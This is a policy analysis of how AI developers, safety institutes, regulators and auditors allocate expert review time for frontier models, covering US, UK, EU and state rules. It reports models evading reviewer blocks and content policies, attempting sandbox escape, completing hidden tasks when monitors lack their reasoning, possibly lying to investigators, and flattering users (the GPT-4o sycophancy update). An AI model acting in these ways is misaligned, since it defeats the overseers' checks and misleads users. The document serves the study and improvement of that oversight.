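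To assess misalignment, testers need to know what a model will do as well as what it can do. Its behavior can vary greatly between similar situations. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated reviewer blocked the model's action. Astra never tried to get around the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In another test, where the barrier was an error message or a content policy, Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. OpenAI wrote both tests after training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. For this kind of risk, testing a wide range of situations is probably more useful than studying one very thoroughly.

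Under the equal-return rule, the next expert-week should go to the field where it would remove the most risk, which may be one with few tests so far. Neither company publishes how much staff time it spends on its tests, so outsiders can't check whether that time is well divided among fields.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

A developer can avoid some of the most expensive tests through precautionary classification, which means applying the safeguards for a capability threshold without proving that the model has crossed it. OpenAI did this in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. GPT-6 Astra's High classification in biology is also precautionary, and OpenAI says further laboratory trials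 might eventually change it. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model gives significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats its recent Claude models as if they do.

Precaution saves the most time on human trials. One trial for Claude Opus 4.6 took up to ten expert-weeks of participants' time. Repeating it for five launches would take up to 50, and the results might still be unclear. Precaution also lets the safety team start earlier. Under OpenAI's framework, staff begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision.

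Much of the expert work then moves to the safeguards. OpenAI's staff have to list the ways someone could cause the harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure those safeguards and what result is good enough. In its framework, OpenAI expects most releases to need little extra testing of this kind because they can reuse existing safeguards. This expectation is more reasonable for a separate classifier than for the model's own refusals.

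Testing safeguards is also hard to finish because a determined attacker can keep trying, so in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A low failure rate in a short test can therefore be misleading, and reviewers need to consider how quickly the company would notice and block the attacker.

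A precautionary decision at one threshold doesn't settle whether a model has reached the next, so OpenAI still had to decide whether Astra was Critical in biology, meaning that it could help an expert create a dangerous new agent or could complete the work without people. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on predicting how well variants of a viral shell would package, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, so the conclusion that Astra is not Critical is less firm than the exact scores make it seem.

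Assuming the worst at the Critical level would be much more disruptive, because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A mistaken classification could then do enough harm to justify a lot of expert testing. Precaution also burdens users at lower levels. Anthropic's broader biology safeguards for Opus 5.5 also restrict legitimate research that could have harmful uses. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 narrower safeguards because it judged them less capable of helping with new weapons. For Haiku 5.5, it based that judgement on automated tests alone. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA, but struggled to turn its predictions into designs.

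If a company always takes the precautionary route and never runs another human trial, it will also have no good way to tell whether its automated thresholds are too strict or too lax. An occasional trial would let it check them without delaying every launch.

### How far AI systems can do the reviewing

In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said more automation might speed up reviews in future. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were building test scenarios, playing the users and grading the results. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. For Opus 5.5, another Claude model created situations that might lead it to leave its sandbox, a walled-off test environment. Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of them.

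At five minutes per task, a person would need 4,500 hours, or about 112 expert-weeks, to review the 54,000 coding tasks in OpenAI's simulation. AI judges let OpenAI compare Astra with its predecessor on realistic work, and Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags. Some of these flags will be wrong, but the comparison can still be valid if the judge treats both models alike.

A test result is unreliable if the AI judge's mistakes depend on which model it is judging. Anthropic's cyber test for Mythos 5.1 asked an AI judge whether each successful attack had used the intended flaw, and each tested model judged its own attacks. A model that misunderstands how its attack worked may repeat the mistake when judging it. Comparisons between models are also harder to interpret, because the judge changes along with the attacker. Wrongly accepting an attack in a danger test at least errs on the side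 of caution, but in an alignment audit, a blind spot shared by the model and its judge would make the model look safer than it is.

When AI reviewers tend to miss the same problems, adding a less accurate human can help more than adding a second AI. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same problem 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of r, the figure is 0.01 + 0.09r, which is 5.5% when r is 0.5. Replacing the second AI with a person who misses 30% of problems, but whose errors are independent of the first AI's, lowers the figure to 3%.

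OpenAI retired a DNA-design test partly because another AI model graded the designs, and OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model had made real progress or had learned to imitate the grader's errors. Its new tests use laboratory measurements. In cyber work, software can often provide a similar outside check. When OpenAI found that the public grader for one benchmark couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash, it added an AI agent to investigate. The agent also tested whether repairing the suspected code stopped the attack from working, so its conclusion didn't depend only on reading the transcript.

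How much an AI reviewer catches also depends on whether it can read the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of hidden tasks, automated monitors almost always caught Opus 5.5 when they could read its reasoning. When they couldn't, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The same automated reviewer may therefore be much less useful to an outside evaluator without access to that reasoning than to the developer.

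None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of AI and expert reviewers on the same releases, and most of it comes from companies describing their own methods. The published results support the conclusion that AI reviewers are good at covering many cases, but that somebody needs to check the cases they clear. This is narrower than Mowshowitz's conclusion from the review of Claude Opus 4.6, which was that Anthropic's assessment process "is breaking down".

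That check can be fairly small. If an expert reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI reviewer cleared and finds no missed problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts contain one. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. The check works only if the expert can recognise the problem in a transcript, and it would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. For behaviour that rare, an expert's time is better spent designing situations that make it more likely.

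## How governments, evaluators and auditors choose what to examine

A developer has to give everything it releases some review, but a government institute or outside evaluator can skip most releases, so it first has to decide which models to examine. Britain's AISI looks for the strongest models overall. The American government looks for models with dangerous cyber abilities. The European Union requires companies to assess all of their most advanced models but lets them do less for some.

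### The British institute's criteria

In its early guidance on evaluation, AISI said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. One way to identify them was to use scaling laws, which link the computing power used to train a model to its capabilities. AISI admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems. Training compute has also become a weaker guide since then. AISI thought it would be better to test a model whenever it overtook the previous best, even during training, and again after major updates.

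In choosing what to test for, AISI also prefers risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that nobody else is doing. Its four priorities were misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and safeguards. Some of this overlaps with OpenAI's own testing, but AISI also examines whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, a danger that OpenAI handles outside its main framework. Outside testers may add most in areas like this, where the developer's own rules require less.

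AISI then sets the depth in three tiers:

| Tier | Work | Reason to use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | First look at a model | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | Light tests suggest a gain over the previous best in a dangerous area | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes a human uplift trial | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from the standard tier | Several weeks |

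By these estimates, the three working days that AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6 would cover little more than the light tier. With so little time, AISI has to prepare deeper tests before the lighter ones show whether a model needs them. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. It also didn't know how often a light test would miss a danger that a deeper one would find.

Since September 2025, AISI has tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, among others. Most of these were among their developer's strongest models at launch, which fits the stated criterion. Opus 5 is a partial exception, because it was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. AISI may have chosen it because Anthropic had loosened a safeguard, or because Anthropic offered access. Before launch, AISI can choose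 only from the models that developers are willing to share with it.

### How the American order selects models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models for a single kind of danger. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process with three main steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber ability and set a threshold.
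2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.
3. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

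The benchmark therefore works like a screening suite that saves specialists from examining models that pose little cyber danger. But a model with exceptional biological ability and ordinary hacking skills would not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

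The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but companies may not feel free to refuse. In late June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and objected to making such a process the long-term default. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

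This pressure probably brings more American models into review than the order's wording would. It has much less effect on companies that don't need the US government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

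The White House finalised the framework in August and told Axios that it did not plan to publish it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. Axios learned that it explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The framework can therefore affect these models only before release, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the framework has not blocked all British access to models.

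### Whether the standard should be secret

There are good security reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic cyber benchmark could show attackers which methods work and reveal what the government knows about its adversaries. AISI, which publishes much more, also says detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might use them. Secrecy also keeps test material out of training data, so a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers.

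The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside experts can catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, the NSA will clear dangerous models and collect little evidence that it was wrong, much as a team that never reviews low-ranked releases finds no flaws in them.

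The Federation proposes that cleared outsiders check the work. These would be federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The tests could remain unpublished, but each review would take longer and cost more. The centres also depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the agency whose standard they were checking.

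Critics also worry about fairness. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed it. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for a review, while a small one may not know whether it needs one. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a computing or capability screen that tells developers whether to expect a review. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmarks than for the screen. The screen would not have to be very precise, because it would be used to start a conversation with the government.

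### The uncertain role of the Commerce Department's testing centre

The order does not give the Commerce Department's testing centre a named role in its selection process. It only directs the responsible agencies to consult the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Yet the centre, then called CAISI, had agreements with five developers by May 2026. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its evaluators could look for national security risks. Those risks are not limited to cybersecurity, and the centre tested Opus 4.6 for biology-related risks, for example.

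The NSA could sensibly concentrate on cyber attacks and the Commerce Department's centre on biology and other fields, but the order doesn't establish this division. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks, or what resources they would have. Until the government settles who does what, a developer may have to run the same cyber tests for two agencies while neither takes full responsibility for biology. The centre has also lost directors and other staff, which makes it harder for it to claim a clear role.

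### When Europe requires a full assessment

The European Union leaves most testing to companies but gives them more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a legal category that the Commission says covers the most advanced models, from a small number of providers.

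The Code has two levels of assessment. Throughout a model's life, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it must describe and justify. It can base these trigger points on time, training compute, development stage, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or what tools it has. Worrying test results, serious incidents or findings from monitoring after release can lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

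The company must do a full assessment at least before it places the model on the European market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must also repeat the process when certain conditions for updating its report to regulators apply. In OpenAI's procedure, a serious incident is one such condition.

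A company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can spend the time saved on what has changed, but someone has to check that the old evidence still applies. For example, an analysis of how criminals would use a model could remain valid after a small update, while a test of the old classifiers would not.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can do without them if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exception weakens the requirement when experts are scarce. If several developers launch models in the same month and every qualified biology group is busy, the last developer to look for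 an evaluator may be able to proceed without one.

The "similarly safe" test relies partly on comparable benchmark performance. It is a legal version of carrying over an earlier conclusion, and it has the same weakness, because equal scores don't show that the safeguards work equally well. It can still save companies considerable work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that they can also avoid publishing summaries of the safety frameworks and reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

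The Code's norm for evaluating most systemic risks is at least 20 business days, or four weeks. At that pace, one outside team could have covered only half of the OpenAI and Anthropic launches since June. The team could just have kept up if the other half had qualified as similarly safe and the launches it reviewed had been evenly spaced. But launches come in clusters, and most documented testing windows were shorter than the norm.

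The Code could also help outside evaluators plan. For each kind of systemic risk with defined tiers, a company has to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities. If evaluators saw these estimates, they could reserve biologists or cyber specialists before a model was ready. The company has to include the estimates in the framework it gives the European AI Office, but evaluators will benefit only if someone shares them.

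The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, but there is little public evidence yet of how its AI Office has used them. One route to an investigation is an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which The Next Web (2026) says the EU established on 1 June. The panel can issue an alert if it finds that a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Such alerts would direct attention to a particular danger, so a model's rank or training compute would matter less. But someone outside the developer would first need enough access to notice the danger.

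### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 lead reviewers to examine company documents more than to test models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own methods of managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, so that government bodies can check the companies' claims. Reviewers therefore have to look at a company's safety framework, its evidence that the framework works, and its incident reports. New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, although New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027.

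Checking companies' claims is the difficult part. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no robust requirement for third-party verification. ARI argues that without one, California might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. It quotes an earlier California policy report that pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. An official who reads only what an AI company chooses to publish could be misled in the same way.

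Ziosi agrees that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. The state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and both choices affect how much time experts will need. A vague framework is quick to read but hard to check, while a very detailed one could take weeks to compare with a company's records. If companies report every small incident, reviewers will need a good way to find the few that matter.

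California also aims to build a system to help companies find third-party assessors, according to CIO Dive. An AI governance specialist told the publication that she anticipated more audits would follow, whether required or expected. That would increase demand for experts before it is clear who can do the work.

### Auditing a company and testing a model

Checking whether a company follows its rules (a process audit) often requires different people from testing what a particular model does. An auditor has to read records, interview staff and follow a decision through the company, and needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. A model tester may need to know how to grow a virus or break into a browser.

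Auditing a company and testing its models can each find problems that the other would miss. For example, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Company emails reportedly showed that executives wanted faster testing and that appropriate security checks did not take place. An auditor with access to the emails could have found this, but a tester with access only to the model could not. Reading OpenAI's procedures, however, would not have revealed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test.

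An audit takes less expert time per release than a deep review of each model because one audit can cover procedures that apply to every launch. As a hypothetical example, if an audit takes 30 expert-weeks a year and a deep review of one model takes 12, then for a company with ten launches a year, the audit would take three expert-weeks per launch, a quarter of the time needed for model reviews. However, the audit won't find a latent flaw that the company's procedures were never designed to catch.

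Auditors could also help model testers choose where to work. If an audit found that a company had consistently put too little effort into eliciting its models' biology capabilities, testers could examine its next biology result more closely. The auditor would have to share its findings with the testers before the model's launch, and a yearly report would often arrive too late.

### The White House Accord's auditors

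The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 combines elements of both approaches. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, bring in third-party evaluators and have an independent committee of each company's board review its progress. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission now lead the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

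On 3 December, members of the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor for model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so there is no evident legal penalty for missing a deadline.

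The auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards. A company could consult its auditor when writing them, but the auditor would then have to judge standards it had helped write. The companies would do better to agree on the standards first, or at least to have someone else draft them.

Six companies will also be looking for auditors in the same few weeks. If each audit needed five full-time specialists, the accord would occupy 30 people, or 1,440 expert-weeks over 48 working weeks. That would be enough for 120 twelve-week model reviews. The accord should take much less time than that from model testing, because many auditors will come from accounting or computer security. But each team also needs people who understand AI evaluations, and small testing groups could lose staff to firms that pay more.

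Hiring an outside firm doesn't by itself make the results independent. The Next Web describes an investigation into an incident it had covered in July 2026. The investigators' AI tool, the subject and the funding all came from one company. A version of the model the investigators used had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that the model had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". An auditor who relies on a company's own models to search its records would face the same problem.

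### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, such as the Accenture team that Anthropic announced in September 2026, work inside a developer over a long period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that month to match Anthropic's commitment. Embedded evaluators may be able to follow a model during training and watch decisions about it, which an outside tester with a week of access can't do.

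Embedding also saves setup time. If an outside specialist needs two weeks to prepare for each of five launches, an embedded specialist who prepares only once would save eight weeks. The embedded specialist could also notice small changes to tools and safeguards that no single launch review would catch.

However, an embedded specialist is hard to move. Under the equal-return rule, a biologist should leave one company when a week at another would remove more risk, but an embedded biologist will usually stay, even during a quiet month. Moving people more often would create other problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another.

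Evaluators also need freedom to choose their questions. AISI counts the freedom to decide which risks to test as one of the advantages of independence. A company that writes the list of tasks can get excellent answers to its own questions and still miss problems it hasn't thought of. An embedded evaluator may find it harder to pursue an unwelcome question if the company can end the contract. It would help to reserve some of the evaluator's time in the contract for its own questions, and to give it the right to publish the results after removing dangerous details.

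### Sharing tests between reviewers

Duplicating work sometimes wastes scarce time. Under the detection formula used earlier, four expert-weeks of testing have a 63% chance of finding a flaw. If a second group spends another four expert-weeks on different but equally good tests, the chance rises to 86%, but it stays at 63% if that group repeats the same tests without mistakes.

Reviewers make mistakes, and repeating a test can expose them. Suppose two groups each have a 10% chance of setting up a test so badly that its result is useless. If they work independently, the chance that both get it wrong is 1%. A repeat is therefore most valuable when a release decision depends on one result. It is also useful when groups disagree, as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities. If OpenAI, SecureBio and Sequitur Research had all run a few identical tests, we could tell more easily whether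 their findings differed because of the questions or how they set up the model.

In a good division of labour, the groups would share a small core of tests and spend the rest of their time on their own work. Much of what this needs already exists. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and began joint testing with its American counterpart in 2024. The European Commission's Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing the classified American benchmarks would be much harder, so foreign institutes may have to build similar cyber tests from scratch.

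### How much access outsiders should have

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't say exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they think correspond to the three standards in the Code:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | They can question the model and see its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
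| AL2, "the state of the art" | They also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | They can examine the internal workings fully, train the model further and get comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Wider access can help evaluators learn more in the same testing time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer runs to get a precise result. One who can read the company's own test results can avoid repeating those tests and look for gaps. Charnock and colleagues also argue that more access and time reduce false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and correct mistakes. This should appeal to developers, since a false alarm could delay a safe model.

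Each outside team takes up the time of the AI company's employees, who have to set up secure accounts, answer technical questions and prevent leaks of confidential information. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses, and a detailed report on how to defeat a classifier would help an attacker who obtained it. The staff who can manage these risks may also be the ones the company needs for its own safety tests.

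Suppose that hosting an outside specialist for a week takes one day of an internal expert's time. On risk alone, hosting is worthwhile if the specialist's week removes more than a fifth as much risk as an internal expert's week. This threshold is easy to meet, especially if the specialist brings a method the company lacks. It is higher when ten small groups each need separate accounts, contracts and explanations. In that case, two groups that work in depth could improve safety more than ten that do little more than repeat the company's tests.

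Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the load by following common standards and appointing a liaison. They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden, since companies already accept outside assessments voluntarily. This argument is weak because a company that accepts a week of questions and answers may still find AL3 too burdensome. The timing of the work is easier to improve. Hosting outsiders is hardest in the last days before a launch, when employees are fixing safeguards and analysing their own results. If a company arranged contracts and accounts in advance and let outsiders practise on an older model, it could give them more access while taking up less staff time in those days.

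## Harms that appear late or cannot be undone

More access before a launch helps reviewers only with problems that a test can reveal in the time they have. Some harms appear only after months of ordinary use. Others appear quickly, but the developer can't repair them by withdrawing the model. A harm can have either property without the other:

| | Withdrawing the model largely ends the harm | Withdrawing the model does not undo the harm |
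|---|---|---|
| Appears soon | Real case: an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI restored the older version within days | Hypothetical: in its first week, a hosted model helps a criminal publish a hospital's patient records |
| Appears late | Hypothetical: after nine months, an auditor finds that a model has been ranking job applicants unfairly, and the employer replaces it and reconsiders them | Hypothetical: two years after a developer publishes a model's weights, better laboratory software lets the model help make a dangerous virus |

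Few harms are fully reversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest cleared by farmers, which may grow back but with different ecological features. Similarly, OpenAI could stop GPT-4o from flattering people, but it could not undo an impulsive decision someone had already made with the model's encouragement.

How late a harm appears determines what reviewers can find before launch, and how reversible it is determines what a mistake will cost.

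### The value of waiting

The economics of irreversible decisions began with land use. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, when they may know more about what the forests are worth. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument for preserving natural areas.

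A developer deciding whether to release a model faces the same choice. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model would bring a benefit of 10 units a month for 12 months and has a 5% chance of a latent flaw. If the developer cannot reverse the release and the flaw would cause 600 units of harm, releasing now is worth 120 − 0.05 × 600, or 90. With a one-month review that is certain to find the flaw, the developer loses a month of benefit but never releases a flawed model, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 110, or 104.5.

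Now suppose the flaw becomes apparent within a month and the developer can withdraw the model at a loss of 60. If the model is flawed, the developer gains 10 and loses 60, a net loss of 50. Releasing now is therefore worth 0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 50, or 111.5, which is more than the review is worth.

| | Release now | Wait a month and find any flaw | Wait a month and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
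| Irreversible, loss of 600 | 90 | 104.5 | 80 |
| Model can be withdrawn, loss of 60 | 111.5 | 104.5 | 102 |

Waiting without learning anything makes both cases worse, as the last column shows. The OECD likewise says that delaying an environmental decision gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

Arrow and Fisher called the value of this information "quasi-option value". In the irreversible case it is 104.5 − 80, or 24.5 units. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing it with the net gain from waiting, which is 14.5 units here. Information can't make waiting worse, but if the chance of a flaw were below about 2%, the developer should still release at once, even though it could never take the model back.

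Real reviews can miss flaws. If a one-month review finds the flaw with probability d, waiting is worth 80 + 24.5d, so d must be at least 41% for the review to be worthwhile. Under the detection formula used earlier, one specialist would reach 41% after just over two weeks. Four weeks would give a 63% chance and make waiting worth about 95.5. The risk of irreversible harm can therefore justify the first month of review, but if that month turned up nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall to 1.9%, and even a perfect second month would lose slightly more value than it gained.

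Releasing now is worth less when a harm takes longer to notice. Suppose the developer can withdraw the model, but the flaw does 60 units of harm in every month before anyone notices it. If noticing it takes m months, releasing now is worth 114 − 2.5m units. A one-month review certain to find the flaw would be better than releasing now if m were above 3.8. But reviewers often can't find such a flaw in a month, because it appears only after many months of use. The review then lowers the value of the release by 9.5 units without preventing any harm, however slow the harm is.

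Fisher and Hanemann call this problem "dependent learning". Some facts can be learned only by carrying out the risky activity, as when a company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. They thought this was fairly rare in environmental decisions, where separate research could usually answer the question. AI has examples of both kinds. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps novices with biology before anyone releases it, but researchers can observe a year of reliance on a chatbot only if people use it for a year.

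*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that when people learn about harms through adoption, this generally favours faster adoption, because harms then come to light sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* acknowledges that the argument is weaker when a rollout is irreversible, since people may learn about a harm they can no longer fix.

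Staged access, in which a developer releases a model to a small group first, can resolve part of this conflict. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about risks over time, it should adopt a technology slowly at first and faster later. Suppose the developer in the irreversible case gives a tenth of users the model for a month, and a flaw would show up in that time and cause a loss of 60 at that scale. This plan is worth 102.5, almost as much as the perfect private review, and it can also reveal problems that appear only in use.

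### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how a developer can have useful evidence before a launch and still release a flawed model. An update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It praised people too readily, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

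The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed.

Before launch, experts at OpenAI talked to the model in what they informally called "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Automated tests of its behaviour gave generally good results, and people seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of real users. OpenAI's launch process included neither a test for sycophancy nor the company's ongoing research on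 emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training signal, since both depended partly on what users liked in the moment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reports OpenAI's initial statement that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. More A/B testing of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

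The reversal was quick:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed on Friday.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to changing its reviews so that behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations even for small updates. OpenAI's account doesn't show how well these changes have worked since.

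A vague concern can justify a short delay even when it doesn't justify cancelling a launch. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 17%. For the model in the earlier example that the developer can withdraw, releasing now would then be worth about 90 units, while a one-week test that was certain to find any flaw would be worth about 97. Without the testers' concern, the same test would make almost no difference. An expert's hunch may therefore be most useful for choosing the next test.

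### Emotional reliance and other slow harms

OpenAI caught the GPT-4o problem within days partly because the change was abrupt. If people come to depend on a chatbot gradually, there may be no single day when anything looks wrong.

Many people might be affected. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half did. These figures measure exposure rather than harm, and some of those people may well have benefited.

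The longest of the recent studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional or user-made characters. It surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, and to use them more for companionship. People who used the chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

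The links were weak, however, and 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier well-being, but they measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey. They therefore can't show whether using chatbots led people to see their friends less or whether people who were already seeing their friends less turned to chatbots.

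Randomised trials deal with this problem better, but most are short. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games each day. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With two equal groups, a trial of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 3,100 people. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but it does not rule out a small effect or one that takes a year to appear.

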